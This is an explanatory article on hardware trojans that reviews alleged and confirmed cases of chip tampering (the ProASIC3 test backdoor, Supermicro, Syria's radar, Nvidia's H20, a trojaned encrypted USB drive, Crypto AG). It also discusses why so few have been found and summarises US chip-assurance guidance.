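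A proof also cannot keep a chip running. If a trojan shuts the prover down, the verifier can only report the failure or switch the system to a safe mode. That may be enough for a payment system that can wait, but an attacker who wants to disable a radar has succeeded. A backup chip from another maker would help, as long as the same attacker cannot shut it down too. The owner could also keep a trusted chip in reserve, but it would be slower, perhaps too slow for some tasks.

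## Has a hardware trojan been found in a real product?

As of late 2026, apparently no hardware trojan has been found in a real product, if "found" means that outsiders have examined a chip on sale and confirmed that someone secretly put a malicious circuit in it. Becker and colleagues knew of no real case when they published their dopant trojans in 2013. Sisejkovic and colleagues wrote in January 2023 that hardware trojans "have not been reported in the wild". *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, from March 2026, introduces the threat by listing what an attacker could do, and names no incident.

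Yee Wei Law, of the University of South Australia, disagrees, writing in an online glossary that there are plenty of examples both inside and outside academia. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a hardware trojan. The glossary's definition covers any hardware modified to hide a malicious function from its user, which could include a circuit board with an extra part. The public record is also incomplete, because governments need not publish what they find. For example, the US National Academies' *The Growing Threat to Air Force Mission-Critical Electronics* (2019) is public only as an unclassified summary.

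### The factory key in the ProASIC3

The ProASIC3 is a reprogrammable chip from Actel, an American company that Microsemi bought in 2010. Customers, some of them military, load their own circuit designs into it, and its security features are supposed to stop anyone else from reading those designs back out. In *Breakthrough Silicon Scanning Discovers Backdoor in Military Chip* (2012), Sergei Skorobogatov of Cambridge University and Christopher Woods of Quo Vadis Labs reported that undocumented commands on the chip's JTAG port could bypass these features. A secret key protected the commands, and the researchers extracted it with a side-channel measurement. They wrote that anyone with the key could read out a customer's design, replace the encryption keys or permanently damage the chip. The commands were built into the silicon, so no update could remove them.

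Microsemi denied designing any feature to bypass a customer's security. It said the researchers were describing an internal facility for factory testing and failure analysis, which it disabled before shipping. According to the company, once a customer had programmed a chip, only the customer's passcode could open the facility, and the customer could choose a setting that blocked all passcodes. Microsemi added that it could not confirm or refute the findings without access to the researchers' equipment.

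Both sides accept that the chip contained a hidden test facility, but they disagree about its purpose and how well Microsemi had locked it. Some press reports blamed China, though the researchers had offered no evidence for this and their early summary said that the manufacturer had put the backdoor there. Robert Graham, a security consultant, replied that chip designers routinely leave in debugging functions of this kind, and Polian and colleagues later treated the case the same way. This explanation is more likely, since manufacturers have an everyday need for such access and nobody has shown that anyone used it against a customer. A stolen key could still expose an owner's secret design, whatever the designer intended.

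### Bloomberg and the Supermicro boards

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Big Hack* reported that Chinese military agents had arranged for factories in China to add tiny chips to server motherboards made for Supermicro, an American company. The boards had supposedly reached almost 30 other companies, including Amazon and Apple. Bloomberg cited 17 anonymous people but did not publish a photograph of an infected board or a laboratory report.

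Amazon, Apple and Supermicro all denied Bloomberg's story, and Apple's chief executive called for a retraction. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the US Department of Homeland Security said they had no reason to doubt the companies. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware-security trainer quoted by name in the article, said afterwards that its technical details closely matched hypothetical examples FitzPatrick had given the reporter. Supermicro hired outside investigators, who tested a sample of boards, including the type shown in the article, and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer article in February 2021, again without a board that others could examine. The TAME forum, a group concerned with trustworthy microelectronics, describes the original article in a report as "heavily disputed".

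The missing board counts heavily against this story. An extra component on a motherboard is far easier to find than a few extra gates inside a chip, because an inspector can X-ray the board or compare it with its drawings. Thousands of suitable boards were in use, and their owners had good reason to look after October 2018. The attack was feasible. Trammell Hudson, a security researcher, showed in December 2018 that a small implant on a Supermicro board could interfere with the controller that manages the server. But even if Bloomberg was right, the attackers added a part to the board and left its chips as designed, so this was not a hardware trojan in the sense used here.

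### The silent radar in Syria

Israeli aircraft destroyed a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria on 6 September 2007, and Syrian air defences failed to stop them. Bloggers soon suggested that commercial processors in the Syrian radar had contained a hidden "kill switch", which someone had triggered by sending a code. Sally Adee reported this speculation in *The Hunt for the Kill Switch* (IEEE Spectrum, May 2008). She also quoted an anonymous American defence contractor, who made a separate claim that a European chip maker had built a remotely accessible kill switch into its microprocessors. The contractor did not name the company.

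No one has publicly produced a chip from the radar, a description of the kill switch or the name of anyone who installed it. Ordinary electronic warfare can also explain the event more simply. Aviation Week reported in 2007 that Israel had jammed and interfered with the air-defence network from outside and bombed a radar site. Israel acknowledged the raid in March 2018 but said nothing about a chip. The kill-switch story is a guess made to fit the event. No one has disproved it, and it is hard to see how anyone outside Syria or Israel could.

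### China's questions about the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 AI chip for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. On 31 July 2025, shortly after the American government agreed to let sales resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain what it called backdoor security risks in the chip and to hand over supporting documents. The regulator pointed out that American lawmakers wanted exported AI chips to have location tracking. It also said that, according to American AI experts, Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely.

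Nvidia answered that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in a blog post that the chips also have no kill switches or spyware, and argued that building in such features would be a gift to hackers.

The regulator released no circuit, measurement or test result with the summons, and the allegation remains unproved. The lawmakers' proposal is weak evidence for it. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would have required exported chips to have a way of verifying their location, which suggests that its sponsors thought the chips lacked one. Both sides also had something to gain, since Nvidia wanted to sell the H20 and Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. China is better placed than most accusers to settle the question, because it has plenty of H20s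 and laboratories that can take them apart. If it published the layout of a suspicious circuit, others could check the claim. Nvidia would find it harder to disprove the allegation, because no document can show that a chip with billions of transistors contains nothing extra.

### A certified USB drive

In *Interdiction in Practice* (2017), Swierczynski, Fyrbiak and colleagues put a working trojan into a commercial product, a Kingston USB drive that encrypts everything its owner saves. The drive had a level 2 certificate under FIPS 140-2, the US government standard for cryptographic equipment. It encrypts data with AES on a reprogrammable chip. The researchers assumed an attacker who intercepts the drive on its way to the buyer.

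They worked out enough of the chip's undocumented configuration to find the AES circuit and change it to make the cipher a linear function. Each output bit was then a sum of input and key bits, so an attacker who knew 32 blocks of the original data and their encrypted versions could decrypt the rest. The owner would notice nothing in normal use because the drive used the same altered cipher to encrypt and decrypt, so every file came back intact. Someone would have to compare the encrypted data with the output of a correct AES program to detect the change.

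This attack shows that someone without the manufacturer's help can alter a certified product's circuit and leave it apparently working. It does not show that a foundry could do the same to a fixed chip, which has no stored configuration to rewrite. The certificate applied only to the original design, so it did not cover a drive that someone changed afterwards.

### Sabotage that came to light in other ways

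States have certainly tampered with hardware. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed employees of the US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepting servers and routers in transit and installing hidden firmware, the software stored inside a device. The agency also had USB cables containing radio transceivers. In September 2013 the New York Times reported from the same documents that the NSA had found ways into some encryption chips, either by working with chipmakers to insert backdoors or by exploiting flaws. A backdoor inserted into a chip would be a hardware trojan by most definitions, but an exploited flaw would not, and the newspaper did not name any of the chips.

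The nearest thing to a confirmed case is the cipher machines that the Swiss company Crypto AG sold to more than 120 governments. In February 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF used an internal CIA history to reveal that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and had it sell machines with weakened encryption. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry later confirmed that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993. The weakness was in the cipher that the machines were designed to compute, so a buyer who checked every gate against the company's plans would have found no discrepancy.

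Customers had suspected Crypto AG for years, but conclusive proof came from documents and insiders. The same is true of the intercepted routers.

### Rare, or just unseen?

The absence of confirmed trojans could mean that they hardly exist or that nobody is able to find them. How much it says depends on the chance of discovery, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that 20 products with trojans have been on sale since 2013, and that each has the same small chance *d* of exposure in any year. The chance that all 20 are still secret after 13 years is

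(1 − *d*)²⁶⁰.

Nobody has measured *d*. If it is 2 percent, this probability is about half a percent, and the lack of reports would be strong evidence that there are fewer than 20 such products. If *d* is 0.1 percent, the probability is 77 percent, and the lack of reports is very weak evidence.

There are good reasons to think trojans are rare. An attacker who can get into a computer through a software flaw or a stolen password has little need to corrupt a chip and wait months for it to be manufactured. Malicious software is also easier to target, update and delete, whereas a trojan stays in every chip as evidence. Law notes that a real attack has to work robustly, which makes it harder to produce than a demonstration for a publication. The Snowden documents also suggest that trojans are rare, because they describe an agency with a very large budget that mostly used firmware and added devices.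 However, they cover only that agency, and only up to 2013.

However, some attackers want access that software cannot give them, and will pay for it. In September 2024 thousands of pagers with hidden explosives blew up in Lebanon, in an operation that Israel's prime minister later acknowledged. The attackers went to great effort to sabotage a product through its supply chain because their targets had given up mobile phones for fear of surveillance. TAME expects hardware to become a more common target, partly because it lies beneath the software that most defences run on. According to *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, a single person with access to the layout files could insert a trojan by swapping standard cells, and the normal production process would carry the change through to the chips.

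The case that detection is poor is at least as strong. The National Academies found that outside purchasers of chips rarely have the equipment to detect malicious circuits, or enough training to use it. When they suspect a counterfeit, they can more realistically start by inspecting the packaging and paperwork, then check the chip's dimensions and markings. These checks would not reveal a trojan in a genuine chip. Full imaging is slow and destroys the chip. X-ray methods leave it intact, but *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* says that so far they either need a particle accelerator or lack resolution.

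A random inspection programme could separate the two explanations. Suppose a laboratory bought one chip from each of 300 randomly chosen products and compared each chip with its layout. As with opening chips from a single batch, if every chip in 1 percent of products contained a trojan, the laboratory would probably find one, provided that its inspectors could recognise it. To measure how many alterations the inspectors missed, the organisers would have to include some chips with known alterations without telling them which. They would also have to publish the clean results, which companies have little reason to do at present. The programme would still miss trojans that were already in the layouts, such as those from a malicious third-party core, so it would need a similar blind test for design files.

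Harmless hidden features could provide another test of whether outside researchers would have found trojans, because chip companies know how many undocumented test modes their products contain. If researchers usually find these within a few years, they would probably have found some trojans too. If they rarely do, the lack of confirmed trojans is not reassuring. One accidental weakness gives a rough idea of how long discovery can take. In October 2017, researchers led by Masaryk University in the Czech Republic revealed that a shortcut in Infineon's software library had caused its security chips to generate breakable RSA keys since at least 2012, even though the chips had passed official certification. The flaw had gone unreported for five years in widely used products. The researchers found it from the keys alone, without opening a chip, but a trojan waiting for its trigger would produce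 no such evidence.

Investigators could also test the chips that handled a leaked secret when a thorough search finds no software flaw, stolen password or informer to explain the leak. Finding altered chips in a series of such cases would show that trojans had been present but undetected. If every case turned out to have an ordinary cause, that would suggest trojans are rare.

Widespread trojans that are often triggered are unlikely, because somebody would probably have noticed the effects. The public record does not rule out a few dormant ones in military or telecommunications equipment.

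### What governments ask of chip buyers

The Defense Science Board's 2005 warning did not depend on a known case, and neither do current American rules. In July 2022, NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* set out three levels of assurance for custom chips. Under NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance*, a chip's level depends on the national impact if the whole system failed or an adversary subverted it, and on how critical the chip is to that system. Level 3 is for systems whose failure could cause "exceptionally grave harm" or threaten the government's existence, according to Potomac Officers Club's *NSA Posts Cybersecurity Technical Report on DOD's Customizable Microelectronics*.

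By May 2024 the NSA had published guidance on reprogrammable chips for all three levels, and on reviewing third-party cores. On 25 August 2026 it published a catalogue of threats to chips with fixed circuits, and a set of practices for level 1, which applies where a failure could reduce the government's capabilities. Two more reports are to cover the other levels. Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development* reports that the catalogue has 18 categories, including design requirements, computer systems, design software and third-party cores.

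Rambus, which sells chip security technology, describes the level 1 report in more detail. The report builds on an existing rule that Pentagon programmes must use accredited suppliers and processes unless they request a waiver. Slides from NDIA, a defence industry association, quote the underlying policy, which covers chips designed, made or adapted for a specific military use. The new report adds that if accredited suppliers do not do all the work of developing and making a chip, the programme should carry out further checks on the rest.

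Each programme must study its own threats. For level 1, the report describes an attack by the access, technology and investment it needs, the value of its effect to the adversary, and how well the adversary can target it. The programme then chooses among protections such as limiting who can change design files, controlling the design software, reviewing purchased cores and setting conditions for accepting each version of the design. This flexibility is practical, but it means two chips at the same level may have gone through different checks.

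According to Rambus, the report mainly covers packages containing a single chip and excludes the firmware and software that run on it. It generally treats confidentiality as a matter for security rather than assurance, except where the two overlap. The NSA's definition of hardware assurance, as Potomac Officers Club summarises it, lists degraded reliability, denial of service and changed functions as examples of what an adversary might cause. A buyer worried about a trojan that leaks a key would therefore need other guidance as well.

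The Pentagon is also moving towards asking for evidence about chips as well as their suppliers. In an instruction, DoD (2025) directs its research and engineering chief to develop best practices for "assured access to trusted microelectronics". ExecutiveGov describes a policy of weighing test results and security features alongside the choice of supplier. A law Congress passed in December 2022 will bar all federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from three Chinese makers, SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, from December 2027. The law requires no inspection and would not affect a trojan from any other source.

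Private buyers may eventually face similar requests. In September 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, published its *Workshop Report on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware into Standards*, about a January meeting of industry, academic and government specialists. They proposed tiered levels of assurance, ways to trace a chip through its whole life, and purchasing requirements that would give suppliers a financial reason to offer components that buyers can verify. No company has to follow these recommendations.
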